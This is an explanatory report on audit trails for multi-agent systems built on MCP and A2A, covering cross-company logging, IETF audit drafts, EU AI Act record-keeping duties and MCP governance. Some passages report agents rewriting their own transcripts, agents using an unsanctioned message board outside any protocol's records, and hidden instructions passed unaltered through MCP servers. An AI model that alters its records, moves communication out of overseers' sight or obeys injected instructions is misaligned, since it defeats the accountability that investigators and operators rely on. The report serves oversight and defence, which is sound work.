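Suppose the employee tells the office agent to order 90 gloves if fewer than 20 are left. The stock server reports 10. The agent orders 900, and the supplier delivers them. Both companies run MCP 2026-07-28 and A2A 1.0, and both keep complete logs, including the contents of messages. The supplier accepts only an API key and starts a new trace for each incoming request. The records would look like this:

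| Time | Held by | Record | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Host | Employee 27 asks for 90 gloves if stock is below 20 | `chat-5` |
| 10:01 | Host | Calls `get_stock` for gloves and receives 10 | Request 7, trace `0af7…` |
| 10:01 | Stock server | Runs `get_stock` for gloves and returns 10 | Request 7, trace `0af7…` |
| 10:02 | Host | Sends "Please send 900 gloves" and receives a task number | `msg-41`, `task-318`, trace `0af7…` |
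| 10:02 | Supplier's agent | Receives the message with the laboratory's API key and opens a task | `msg-41`, `task-318`, `ctx-12`, trace `c81e…` |
| 10:03 | Supplier's warehouse server | Releases 900 gloves | Request 3, trace `c81e…` |

Several identifiers match. Request 7 and trace `0af7…` connect the host with the stock server. The message and task numbers connect the host with the supplier's agent, and trace `c81e…` connects that agent with the warehouse. If both companies cooperate, an investigator can follow the order from the stock query to the delivery.

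The weakest point is inside the host. Trace `0af7…` connects the stock query with the order but does not show why 90 became 900. To find out, the investigator needs a record of the model's input and output text, which neither protocol requires the host to keep. Without that record, the laboratory can see that the stock query was correct and the order was well-formed, but it has no evidence of where the number changed.

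Attribution also becomes harder at the company boundary. The supplier's records identify the laboratory's API key, but not employee 27 or the office agent, and the trace identifier has changed. Only `msg-41` and `task-318` connect the two companies' logs. If either company failed to keep them, the investigator would have to match orders by time and content. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it a broken attribution chain when each organisation can log its own agents but nobody can join the logs.

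The context identifier, `ctx-12`, doesn't reliably show which customer requested a task. Lotfi and colleagues found that A2A 1.0.0 ties a task to an authenticated client but doesn't do the same for a context. If another customer's agent learned the identifier, it could start a task in the same context, perhaps asking for more gloves. An investigator who grouped the supplier's records by `ctx-12` could then blame the laboratory for that order. The supplier can avoid this by storing the caller's identity with every task.

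### Which records identify the cause?

Three different mistakes would lead to the same delivery:

| Cause | Employee's request | Order message | Warehouse record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee typed an extra zero | 900 gloves | 900 gloves | 900 gloves |
| The office agent changed the number | 90 gloves | 900 gloves | 900 gloves |
| The supplier's agent misread the unit | 90 gloves | 90 gloves | 90 boxes of ten |
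| **Who holds the record** | **Laboratory** | **Both companies** | **Supplier** |

The order message shows which company made the mistake, and it is the only one of these records that both companies hold. If the quantity in it is 900, the laboratory made the mistake, and if it is 90, the supplier did. The supplier cannot tell an employee's typing error from an agent's mistake, because only the laboratory has the original request. The laboratory cannot see how the supplier's agent interpreted the order.

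If the companies' copies of an unsigned message disagree, an outsider cannot tell which is genuine. *HANSARD* (2026) describes the general problem with investigations that involve several agents: "the record is produced by the suspects". The host's records can be particularly weak evidence. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) examined three command-line agents and found that each stored its transcript in files that its own tools could change. Two rewrote their transcripts when running without permission checks. All three accepted a forged entry as a message from the user when they resumed a conversation. The laboratory's evidence that the employee asked for 90 gloves might therefore come from a file that the office agent could edit.

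### When one agent works for two people

The reconstruction is harder if a colleague, employee 31, asks the same agent to prepare the laboratory for an inspection at 10:00. The agent checks the glove stock twice and places one order. The stock server's log contains two almost identical queries from `office-agent`, and the supplier's log contains one order under the laboratory's key, so the order could have come from either employee's request.

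Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove that logs and traces cannot settle such a case if no field links an action to the delegation behind it. If that link is missing, an investigator can assign the action to either delegation without contradicting the records. The paper's six-event example does not work because the two assignments it compares are identical, but the proof does not depend on it.

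A trace does not fill the gap, because it records what caused each step, and the chain of causes can differ from the chain of authority. One request from an employee may lead to separate traces, for instance when an agent retries a failed call an hour later. One trace may also contain actions taken under different permissions, if an agent passes part of the task to a sub-agent with narrower authority.

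Adding a task number to every record helps, as the lender's case numbers did, but Mishra and Sharad point out that retries and sub-agents can create new numbers, and that a flat number does not show which delegation came from which. A missing number is also ambiguous, because the agent may have acted without a delegation or the software may have failed to record one. Mishra and Sharad propose a gateway that attaches a delegation identifier to each tool call as it happens and keeps a separate record of how each delegation led to the next. Both work at Splunk, a Cisco company that sells log analysis software, so their employer could benefit from such a gateway, but this does not affect whether the proof is valid.

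Even a complete set of links is useful only while the linked records exist. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that every intermediate log has to remain available and searchable until the investigation. If the laboratory keeps its logs for a year and the supplier deletes its own after 30 days, anyone investigating a dispute in the second month will have only the laboratory's logs.

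Investigators can sometimes recover part of the missing information from what the agents wrote. Nian and colleagues describe a method that uses signals in the text to identify which agent produced each passage. With all identity data removed, it achieved 21.5% to 24.5% attribution at the agent level, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. The method cannot reconstruct which agents communicated with each other, check whether they followed a policy, or repair altered records. A short message, such as an order for 900 gloves, would also give it only a few words to analyze.

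## Would a single protocol close the gaps, or is a shared audit record enough?

Companies could try to prevent these losses instead of repairing them after an incident. They could run every step of a task on one protocol, or keep several protocols and agree on a common record that covers them all.

### The case for one protocol

If the supplies order used one protocol throughout, an investigator would need to learn only one message format, and a task in progress would have the same label in every log. One monitoring tool could read all the traffic. No bridge would have to turn an approval in one protocol into a permission in another, and a researcher who found a flaw in how approvals worked could report it to a single group of maintainers.

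A single protocol would also reduce the number of protocol pairs whose connections need securing. Five protocols can form ten pairs, and each pair needs its own rules for carrying identities, approvals and task numbers from one protocol to the other.

Engineers at the IETF want common standards but disagree about what these should cover. RIPE Labs' *Birds of a Feather at IETF 126 Vienna* describes a "rush of competing, overlapping protocols" as the background to a July 2026 session on agent communication. In a show of hands there, participants agreed by 155 to 30 that the need for interoperability was clear, and by 154 to 51 that the IETF should form a working group, according to draft minutes from the IETF (2026). But only 38 thought the proposed initial scope was right, while 124 did not. The session aimed to identify which building blocks need a standard, so even that proposal fell short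 of a single protocol.

### When both sides use the same protocol

Two of the eight models built by Zheng and colleagues allow a rough test of whether a single protocol would close the gaps, because each links systems that use the same protocol. One chains MCP servers together, and the other connects separate A2A networks.

| Models | Security obligations | Failed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chained MCP servers | 7 | 5 | 71% |
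| Connected A2A networks | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| **Same protocol, total** | **11** | **7** | **64%** |
| **Different protocols, six pairs** | **32** | **23** | **72%** |

Seven of the 11 same-protocol obligations failed. If they had failed at the same rate as the mixed pairs, about 8 would have. This suggests that a single protocol would leave most of the failures in place.

The comparison isn't controlled, though, because Zheng and colleagues chose the obligations separately for each pair. They list only the layer that covers identity and authority for the connected A2A networks. For MCP with A2A, they add three layers, which cover whether ending something on one side also ends it on the other, whether untrusted text can lead to an action, and whether the audit trail continues. One pair may fail more often than another because it faced different tests. The same-protocol total is also so small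 that one different result would change the rate by nine percentage points.

A fair test would run one task twice and check both runs against the same obligations. The supplier could offer its ordering service first as an A2A agent and then as an MCP server, with everything else unchanged.

The kinds of failure are more informative than the percentages. A single protocol would remove mismatches in meaning, such as two protocols defining consent differently, but not hidden intermediaries, which caused failures in both same-protocol models. It also would not explain how 90 became 900 inside the office agent's host between two messages.

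Zheng and colleagues call for explicit "composition contracts" that limit what a bridge may do. In their models, a contract lists the context, credentials, tools, consents, delegations and audit records that the bridge may read, change or use. A contract for the office agent's host might let it pass stock figures to the model and place orders, but not widen a permission. The same contract could apply between two MCP connections or between MCP and A2A, so it does not depend on which protocols the companies choose.

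### What uniformity would cost

A flaw in a universal protocol or its main SDK would affect every agent at once. Zheng and colleagues sent hidden instructions through three official MCP reference servers, which fetch web pages, query a database and read code repositories. The servers passed on all 11 patterns unaltered. Using several protocols limits how far one such flaw can spread, although the others may have flaws of their own.

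With a single protocol, one group's decisions would also bind every operator of agents, and they would have no other protocol to switch to. Zheng and colleagues cite a dispute over how MCP hosts start and communicate with servers on the same computer. Security researchers reported the behaviour as dangerous, but MCP's developers treated it as intended, so companies that had built products on MCP had to add their own protections. When MCP's maintainers removed sessions in July 2026, operators who had used the session identifier to group their records needed a replacement.

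Agents can also communicate outside any protocol. The independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that agents in an incident that July had used an unsanctioned message board, which no protocol standard would have recorded.

### Common trace fields

The simplest shared record needs only a trace identifier, which both MCP and A2A requests can already carry. Every program on the path has to pass the identifier on, and every company has to store it. Even then, the identifier doesn't show who approved the order.

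Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that trace fields are a reasonable basis for auditing but need to carry identity, delegation and authorisation as well. The September 2026 version of their draft proposes four types of record:

| Record | What it captures | Example in the supplies order |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, responses, approvals and refusals | Employee 27 asks for 90 gloves |
| Action | A call to a tool or service, at the point where it takes effect | The supplier's system accepts an order |
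| Delegation | Authority that one party gives another, with its limits | The office agent lets the purchasing agent place orders until 10:30 |
| Authorisation transition | A change in what someone may do | A manager raises the limit from 500 units to 1,000 |

The last type addresses a weakness of ordinary permission logs. An agent's authority can change during a task, as people approve new steps and tokens expire. An auditor who has every transition in order can work out what the agent was allowed to do at 10:02, even if its permissions had changed by 10:05.

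Each participant would write records for its own part of the task, and web headers could link them. For the supplies order, the headers might be:

```
Audit-Trace-ID: trace-abc
Audit-Parent-ID: int-001
Audit-Actor: office-agent
Audit-On-Behalf-Of: employee-27
Audit-Delegation-Chain: employee-27, office-agent
Audit-Auth-State: auth-001
```

`int-001` refers to the record of the employee's request, and `auth-001` to the permission in force. These headers could reach the supplier even if it accepted only an API key, which partly answers Sweeney's question about steps that do not use OAuth. But the supplier would have to trust the laboratory to give the right names, because in the draft the signed version of the chain stays in the OAuth token, which this supplier never receives.

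A common format can still omit the decisive fact. The draft's sample action record contains the agent, the user, the target, the operation and the scope of the permission, but no arguments, so it would have no place for the quantity, 900. Kühlewind and Birkholz call the field names placeholders, and they want services to record each request as it arrived, not as the agent reported it. A finished standard could therefore include the quantity, but only if someone insists on it.

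The two companies would not need a central database. In one variant, each agent keeps its own store and also sends its records to the other agent's store over their existing connection. Both companies would then hold both accounts of the order before any dispute began. Kühlewind and Birkholz caution that this requires more trust in the agents' operators than an independent store would.

### Logging at gateways

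A gateway requires the least cooperation because the laboratory can install one on its own. The laboratory would route the office agent's MCP and A2A traffic through the gateway, block other ways out of its network, and store every request and reply where the agent cannot edit them. The stock query and the order would then appear in one log, timestamped by the same clock.

The employee's request reaches the host without passing through this gateway, so the log would show an order for 900 gloves but not whether the employee had asked for 90. If the model runs on another company's servers, the laboratory could also send the host's exchanges with the model through the gateway. The log would then include the model's input and output, and the laboratory could see where the number changed.

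The gateway would still miss the supplier's internal steps and calls to local MCP servers, and its records would not show which employee an order was for unless the host labelled the order. It would also attract attackers because it would store sensitive traffic from the whole organisation.

The laboratory also controls the log, which matters if the supplier disputes it. *EP Architecture* (2026), an individual Internet-Draft, considers cases in which an auditor, insurer or regulator has to examine a cross-company action months later. According to the draft, a log the operator controls is "not by itself portable evidence against a dishonest or unavailable operator". The draft accepts ordinary logging where everything happens inside one trusted organisation and no outsider will need the evidence. A gateway may therefore be enough for the stock query but not for the order.

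### Signed receipts in an append-only log

Receipts are meant for disputes in which neither side trusts the other's log. Kühlewind and Birkholz would use the design of the IETF's SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) group. The laboratory signs a record of the order and sends it to a transparency service, which adds it to an append-only log. The service returns a receipt that ties the record to its place in the log. An auditor can later check the record against the receipt without relying on the laboratory's storage.

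Suppose the laboratory sent an order for 900 gloves and registered it at 10:02. It could not later substitute an order for 90, because the new copy would not match the receipt. But the laboratory could have registered a false copy from the start, and the receipt would be just as valid. If the laboratory had registered an order for 90 and the supplier had registered one for 900, the receipts would prove only that neither company had changed its copy since. To settle the dispute, the supplier would need the laboratory's signature on the message the supplier received.

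The draft combines receipts with remote attestation, which provides evidence of which software made a record and how it was configured at the time. Attestation makes it harder to use a doctored recording program, but it does not help if the right program accurately records an order that the model got wrong.

The transparency service has to be independent of both companies. If a service might be compromised, Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend registering records with several services and checking that they agree. To limit the burden, the draft reserves registration for "consequential" records. Someone has to define "consequential" in advance, and a routine order for gloves might not qualify.

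Receipts also cannot ensure that anyone registers a record. If the supplier's record refers to an earlier message that the laboratory cannot produce, the reference at least reveals the gap. But if the supplier's agent forwarded the order to a wholesaler and nobody recorded that step, no later record would point to it. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture does not solve the problem of a service refusing to record what happened, or of all the operators colluding.

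### Zero-knowledge proofs

A company might want to prove something about an agent's messages without showing them to the auditor. For some statements, it can use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the auditor that the statement is true and reveals nothing else. Jing and Qi (2025) built a system that does this for MCP in *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents*.

After two agents finish an exchange, each produces proofs about its own part. One covers how many tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) the agent used. Another covers whether an output is authentic and corresponds to the request. An independent audit provider checks these proofs, and the system can also confirm that messages had the right format and general type. Jing and Qi report that verification added less than 4.14% to total communication costs.

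The system needs more cooperation than a gateway does. Both agents have to produce proofs, a registry has to keep details of certified models, and both companies have to accept the audit provider as neutral. The system also builds on the connection lifecycle of earlier MCP versions, including the opening handshake that version 2026-07-28 removed, so developers would have to adapt it to work with that version.

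These proofs are better suited to a billing dispute than to the supplies order. The supplier could prove how much text its agent had processed, but not whether employee 27 had approved 900 gloves. Developers could write a different proof, such as one showing that an order stayed within a signed limit without revealing the amount ordered or the limit. That would require a signed limit, which the laboratory may never have created.

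### The IETF's AUDIT session

The IETF has considered whether to standardise a shared record. In May, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a session to form a working group. Kühlewind argued that companies have no common way to join the records from their logs, traces and authorisation systems. Most of the parts already exist, including OAuth, W3C's trace format, workload identities and SCITT. The request proposed adapting these and listed only one entirely new item, a data model for the records.

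The IETF declined that request on 6 July, according to its history of the request (2026). It later scheduled an AUDIT session for its IETF 127 meeting, held in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November. This was a "birds of a feather" session, where participants discuss whether a problem deserves a working group. The IETF agenda barred presentations of particular solutions and gave the largest block, 30 of 90 minutes, to open discussion of the scope and charter.

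Kühlewind and Birkholz distinguish logging from auditing in their draft. A log might contain "payment executed" without linking it to the user's request, the approval or the delegation behind it. An audit has to connect all of these and convince outsiders, which an agent's own records cannot do by themselves.

The agenda listed three use cases: an individual user, a company setting up cloud services, and the auditing of audio and text. A common record would have to meet different needs for each. An individual may want to know which agent booked the wrong ticket, while a company may need to know who allowed an agent to start 50 servers. Recorded conversations also raise questions about what to store and who may listen to it.

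Mirja Kühlewind and Henk Birkholz had circulated a draft charter in May. It proposed four kinds of document: an architecture, standard data models, extensions to protocols such as HTTP and OAuth, and advice on deployment. It excluded auditing policies and compliance frameworks. A group with that charter could define a field for an order's quantity, but contracts or the law would have to determine which companies must fill it in and how long they must keep it.

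Flanagan's account of the IETF 127 meetings, published on 1 December, mentions the AUDIT session but no decision to form a group. Even if the IETF forms one, the group will need time to write standards, and the supplier will still have to adopt them.

### Would a shared record become a surveillance tool?

Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that the fields linking records reveal a good deal even without the contents of messages. A trace identifier carried from one company to the next shows that a larger task exists and roughly how big it is. The delegation chain identifies earlier participants, and the references between records show how the work was divided. If the supplier could read all the linked records, it might learn that the office agent had tried two competitors first, and raise its price.

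Replacing contents with fingerprints in a public log only partly protects privacy. The time of an entry still reveals that an interaction took place. A short message is also easy to guess from a plain fingerprint, because someone can compute the fingerprints of "Please send 90 gloves", "Please send 900 gloves" and so on until one matches. Adding a secret random value to each message before computing the fingerprint prevents this.

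Flanagan points out that services identify agents for several reasons, not all of which require the same information. Some want to establish liability or keep out attackers. Others want to protect their business from agents that compare prices and buy without showing the user an advertisement. A field that developers add for auditors could therefore end up in a marketing database.

Pseudonyms can protect the linking fields as well as the user's name. Under the draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz, the laboratory could replace the whole delegation chain with a private code before the order left its network, or it could encrypt the linking identifier so that only a chosen auditor could read it.

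In a dispute between companies, encryption has an advantage over the laboratory's private code because the supplier would receive the link with the order and could give it to the auditor even if the laboratory had lost its records or refused to help. The supplier could not use the link to study the laboratory's business. But the companies would have to agree on an auditor beforehand, and anyone who stole the auditor's key could read every identifier encrypted for it.

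The surveillance objection is strongest against a central store of everyone's prompts and messages, which an audit of the supplies order does not need. It is weaker if each company keeps its own records and discloses the relevant ones in a dispute. Private users have less protection, because they rarely have a say in what their agent's provider or an online shop stores. For an ordinary purchase, the provider and the shop may only need to keep the same order number. They could then compare records of that purchase without linking it to anything else the customer's agent has done.

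## What records does the law require, and from whom?

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require companies to keep logs of what AI systems do if the Act classes those systems as high-risk. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's credit, and AI in certain products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Ordering gloves falls under neither annex, so the Act would not require a log of the supplies order.

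Suppose the laboratory, which is in the EU, also screens job applicants with an agent it bought from a software company. The agent reads applications through MCP and sends degree certificates through A2A to an agent at a checking company. The checking company's agent wrongly reports that one applicant has no chemistry degree, the screening agent rejects the applicant, and the applicant complains.

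The Act's logging duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses the system. The software company is therefore the screening agent's provider, the laboratory is its deployer, and the checking company is neither.

### What the system must log

A high-risk system must be designed so that it can automatically record events throughout its lifetime, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The log must cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation.

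The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for example by their faces. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

The Act does not list the fields that the screening agent must log. Its provider could log every rejection and leave out the checking company's reply. The applicant's lawyer could argue that the reply was relevant to a risk, but could not point to a required field.

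*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that ordinary system logs are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI share the work. Such logs typically cover inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, but many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or a reviewer who did not properly check the work. The three purposes in Article 12 support this reading, since a bad handover can create a risk as easily as a bad output. But Article 12 does not mention delegation or approval, so a provider could defend a narrower log until a regulator or court decides otherwise.

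### Who must keep the logs

Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Data protection law, for example, may require earlier deletion. The current wording of Article 19 is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text.

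Providers must keep technical documentation much longer, until ten years after the system goes on the market. So three years after the rejection, a regulator could still read how the software company designed the screening agent, but might find no record of how the agent treated this applicant.

Both articles also limit the duty to logs "under their control". In the European Commission's *Article 26*, the short summary above the legal text omits this limit when it describes deployers' duty to keep logs for at least six months. The Commission marks its summaries as not legally binding, so the legal text prevails.

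A company can also have a retention policy without having kept the right logs. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot show that the policies cover the AI systems in question, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

In addition to records, Article 26 requires the laboratory to assign competent people to oversee the screening agent and monitor how it works. If the laboratory has reason to think the agent presents a risk, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

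### When the duties begin

Article 12 was due to apply to systems such as the screening agent from 2 August 2026. Less than two weeks before that date, the EU published the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed it along with Articles 19 and 26. The wording of the three articles did not change. The new dates are:

| High-risk system | Logging duties apply |
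|---|---|
| For an Annex III purpose, such as hiring | From 2 December 2027 |
| In an Annex I product, such as a medical device | From 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market by then, for use by public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Already on the market by then, for other users | Only after a significant change in design |

The exemption in the last row could cover many agents for years. It applies to a type and model of system, based on when the first unit went on the market. If the software company sold its first screening agent in November 2027, it could keep selling the same design in 2029 without meeting the logging rules. Developers change agents often, which should end many of these exemptions. But the amendments do not specify whether a new language model, or a move to a new version of MCP, counts as a significant change.

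The rules for products may also become looser. By August 2027 the Commission has to specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and it may then limit several of the Act's requirements for those products, including Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26. AI in machinery will instead get its record-keeping rules through the EU's machinery law, by August 2028.

### Logs outside a company's control

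In the hiring case, the duties would fall like this:

| Company | Role | Logs it is likely to control | Duty to keep them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | Provider | The screening agent's, if it hosts the agent | Article 19 |
| Laboratory | Deployer | The screening agent's, if it runs the agent itself | Article 26 |
| Checking company | Outside supplier | Its own agent's | None, unless that agent is itself high-risk |

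The record in the last row, of how the checking company's agent read the certificate, would explain the mistake, but only that company can see it. Whether the agent is high-risk depends largely on the purpose its own provider gives it. The law would probably cover a provider that sells the agent for evaluating job candidates, but might not cover one that sells a general tool for reading certificates.

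The Act does not define control over a log. If the laboratory's logs sit on a cloud company's servers and the contract lets the laboratory download them, the laboratory probably controls them. This is less clear if the software company hosts the agent and shows the laboratory only a summary on a dashboard. Both articles refer to logs that the high-risk system itself generates, so a log from the laboratory's separate gateway may fall outside the duty, even though the agent cannot edit it.

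Even if all three companies kept complete logs, none of the three articles would require those logs to match. The laboratory could file the rejection under an applicant number, and the checking company could file its reply under an A2A task identifier. Neither would have to store the other's number, use the same format or keep its logs for the same length of time. Article 12 is meant to make one system's functioning traceable, and a company can do that without being able to follow a task into someone else's system. Even one company's logs may not link to one another, as Guda and colleagues found at the lender.

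Article 21 sets the same limit for regulators. A provider must give an authority access to its system's logs on a reasoned request, but only to logs the provider controls. The authority could not use that article to get the checking company's logs from the software company.

### Contracts between companies

Article 25(4) comes closest to a duty that crosses company boundaries. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with any company that supplies AI systems, tools or services used or integrated in that system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines.

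If the software company built the checking service into its agent, the company and the service's supplier could use this agreement to settle which identifiers to store and how long to keep logs, but the article does not require those terms. It exempts suppliers that offer tools or services to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. Many MCP servers are open source, so their developers would not need such an agreement with the provider.

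The agreement is also between the provider and its supplier, which suits software assembled before sale. A2A lets an agent find a partner later, through the partner's Agent Card. If the laboratory itself connected the screening agent to the checking company, the software company might not know about the checking company. Adding the connection could count as a substantial modification, which would make the laboratory a provider with a provider's duties. That depends on whether the system's original assessment foresaw such connections, and whether the new connection affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

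Investigating the complaint may also involve more than one regulator. If the software company had built both the screening agent and the general-purpose model inside it, the European Parliament and Council would have the EU's AI Office supervise the company. The laboratory, as a separate deployer, would remain under a national authority. The two regulators must cooperate. The AI Office can order a company under its supervision to retain data and documents, but such an order would protect only logs that still exist.

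### The unfinished standards

Technical standards are meant to turn the general wording of Article 12 into instructions for developers. They are voluntary, but once the EU formally recognises a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the parts of the Act it covers.

Two standards deal with logging. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events in AI systems (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The European one, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and connects it to the Act. Neither was finished in June, when the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026).

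The contents list in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the May draft of the European standard, covers much more than Article 12 does. It includes requirements for choosing which events to log, reassessing that choice, and storing and protecting the logs. It has separate headings for events that help a provider monitor its product and events that help a deployer monitor the system in use. No heading is specifically about agents, delegation or matching records between companies.

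The draft's general rules could still cover some of these matters. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* explains that the draft distinguishes changes inside an AI system from changes outside it, such as changes in its users or environment. A provider could reasonably treat a new partner agent as an outside change and log it. But two providers could follow that rule and still choose different identifiers, so an auditor would also need something like the IETF's proposed common record.

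The catalogue entry for the ISO/IEC draft gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date of the European version, less than six months before the first logging duties apply. One reason the EU gave for postponing those duties in 2026 was that standards were late. Lagonsin (2026), in *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems*, reported in July that Britain's standards body had already published EN 18286, on which the draft logging standard relies. EN 18286 covers how a provider manages quality, and a company could follow it without deciding what its agents should log.

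These documents carry different legal weight:

| Document | Status | Must a company follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Law, with application postponed | Yes, from the dates above |
| EN 18286 on quality management | Published standard | No |
| ISO/IEC 24970 on logging | Final draft in June 2026 | No |
| prEN 18229-1 on logging | Draft out for comment in May 2026 | No |
| Commission guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26 | Guidance that the Act tells the Commission to write | No, but they explain the law |

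NIST's recommendations on agent identity are also guidance.

Neither the three logging articles nor the 2026 amendments name MCP, A2A or any other agent protocol. The amendments mention "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes that show which kinds of AI an assessment body is qualified to check. Because the logging rules name no protocol, a company cannot escape them by switching protocols, and lawmakers need not amend the Act whenever MCP changes. But no article requires a record of the moment when a task passes from one protocol to another.

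### Stricter rules for financial firms

Financial law sets much more specific record-keeping duties. Under the AI Act, banks and other financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep their AI logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

The EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation (MiFIR) requires investment firms to keep data on their orders and transactions for five years. It also requires them to report many transactions to regulators, including the quantity, the time, the client, and the person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision. If an investment firm's agent bought 900 shares for a client who wanted 90, the report would have to list 900 shares and identify the client and the algorithm. An investigator would need the firm's records to find the client's original request.

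In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires brokers and dealers to keep their business communications for at least three years. The rule does not mention A2A, but an agent's message to a customer about a trade would probably count as a business communication. A firm that stores these records electronically must either prevent anyone from overwriting or erasing them, or keep a time-stamped history of every change. Article 12 of the AI Act has no comparable rule against altering logs.

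These duties cover agents because they apply to the firm and its transactions, whatever software the firm uses. But detailed duties on each firm do not by themselves produce a record that links activity across firms. American brokers already had to keep extensive records when regulators required the Consolidated Audit Trail, a shared system for tracking orders as they move from one firm to another.

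## Who controls the standards?

No law requires MCP or A2A messages to include the approvals and identifiers that an auditor needs, so the maintainers of the two specifications decide whether to require them. Eight people decide what enters MCP, and two of them, both Anthropic employees, can veto any decision. A2A has its own steering committee. The AAIF hosts both protocols, but it cannot make their maintainers adopt a common audit record.

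### The people who run MCP

Model Context Protocol's governance rules create three ranks of maintainer. Ordinary maintainers look after one area, such as an SDK. Core maintainers steer the specification, meet every two weeks to vote on proposals, and can overrule ordinary maintainers by majority vote. Lead maintainers can veto any of these decisions, and they appoint and remove core maintainers. The rules call them "Benevolent Dictator for Life", a joking title long used in open source, and they are expected to explain their reasoning in public.

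MCP's lead maintainers are David Soria Parra, who co-created the protocol, and Den Delimarsky, who took on the role in April 2026. Both work at Anthropic, as does core maintainer Paul Carleton. Clare Liguori, who became a core maintainer in April, works at Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to Model Context Protocol (2026). Nick Cooper works at OpenAI. The other three core maintainers are Peter Alexander, Caitie McCaffrey and Kurtis Van Gent. At least five of the eight maintainers therefore work for companies with seats on the AAIF's board.

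Maintainer seats in the Model Context Protocol project belong to individuals and have no term limit. The project's original governance proposal says this should prevent any single organisation from taking control of the project. A maintainer who changes jobs keeps the seat, and the old employer cannot send a replacement. But the rules do not limit how many maintainers one company may employ.

Only lead maintainers can propose changes to MCP's governance rules. Each change then needs approval from two-thirds of the core maintainers and from LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that MCP legally belongs to. Anthropic's staff therefore cannot rewrite the rules alone. The other core maintainers cannot abolish the veto, even unanimously, unless a lead maintainer proposes it.

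### How a change gets into MCP

Suppose an auditor wants every MCP call that places an order to include a reference to the approval behind it. Anyone can suggest such a change, but Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* set several conditions for a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP):

| Stage | What the auditor needs | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship | A working group that agrees to back the proposal | The working group or, rarely, the core maintainers |
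| Prototype | Working code that reviewers can run | The core maintainers, as part of their review |
| Review | Clear benefits, community support and a good fit with the roadmap | The core maintainers, subject to veto |
| Completion | Specification text, a finished reference implementation and, usually, a conformance test | The sponsor, who checks that all are ready |

A proposal that has no sponsor after 180 days becomes dormant, although its author can revive it by finding one. Working-group leads can also close proposals that do not fit the roadmap, and the author can appeal to the core maintainers. Proposals outside the roadmap's priorities wait longer and must meet a higher standard. The five current priorities include agent identity but not audit, so the auditor would do better to present the approval reference as part of the identity work.

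The guidelines also advise authors to try an idea as an extension first, where possible. An extension goes through the same review, enters a beta stage once accepted, and becomes stable after a second proposal is accepted. The auditor might get an approval reference into an extension sooner than into the core protocol, but the supplier could run a valid MCP server without that extension.

The conformance requirement applies to changes that affect observable behaviour. The test's author must link every "must" and "should" in the proposal to a check or a documented exception, and the reference implementation must pass. A test could confirm that the approval reference field appears and has the right format. But a rule requiring companies to store the reference for a year would not change any message, so it would probably be exempt. Passing the tests would not show that a company had kept a usable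 log.

The release schedule leaves little time to change Model Context Protocol before the EU's first logging duties apply. The protocol's roadmap sets the next release for 30 March 2027, with the review of proposals closing in mid-January. A proposal that starts now is more likely to reach the September 2027 release, less than three months before those duties apply.

### How a feature leaves MCP

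Model Context Protocol's deprecation policy requires at least twelve months between a feature's deprecation and its removal, starting when the maintainers release the version that marks the feature as deprecated. Core maintainers can shorten this to 90 days if the feature has a known vulnerability that nobody can fix in place. They can also keep a deprecated feature for longer.

The policy protects MCP's old logging feature but did not protect the session identifier. The July 2026 version removed sessions without deprecating them first, according to the glossary of Zuplo, a company that sells gateways.

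Another weakness is that the policy allows features to be deprecated for low adoption, but the project has no shared usage data and relies on what SDK maintainers report. An identifier that investigators need only after an accident could look unused to a developer who never reads the logs. Auditors would have to object while the deprecation is under review, because removing the feature later does not require a new proposal.

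### A2A's steering committee

A2A's maintainers make their decisions separately, under a technical steering committee. A2A Protocol's announcement of its move to the AAIF promises protection from "single-vendor constraints" and a roadmap that the community shapes. The announcement does not name the committee's members or explain how they vote, so it does little to help outsiders judge that promise.

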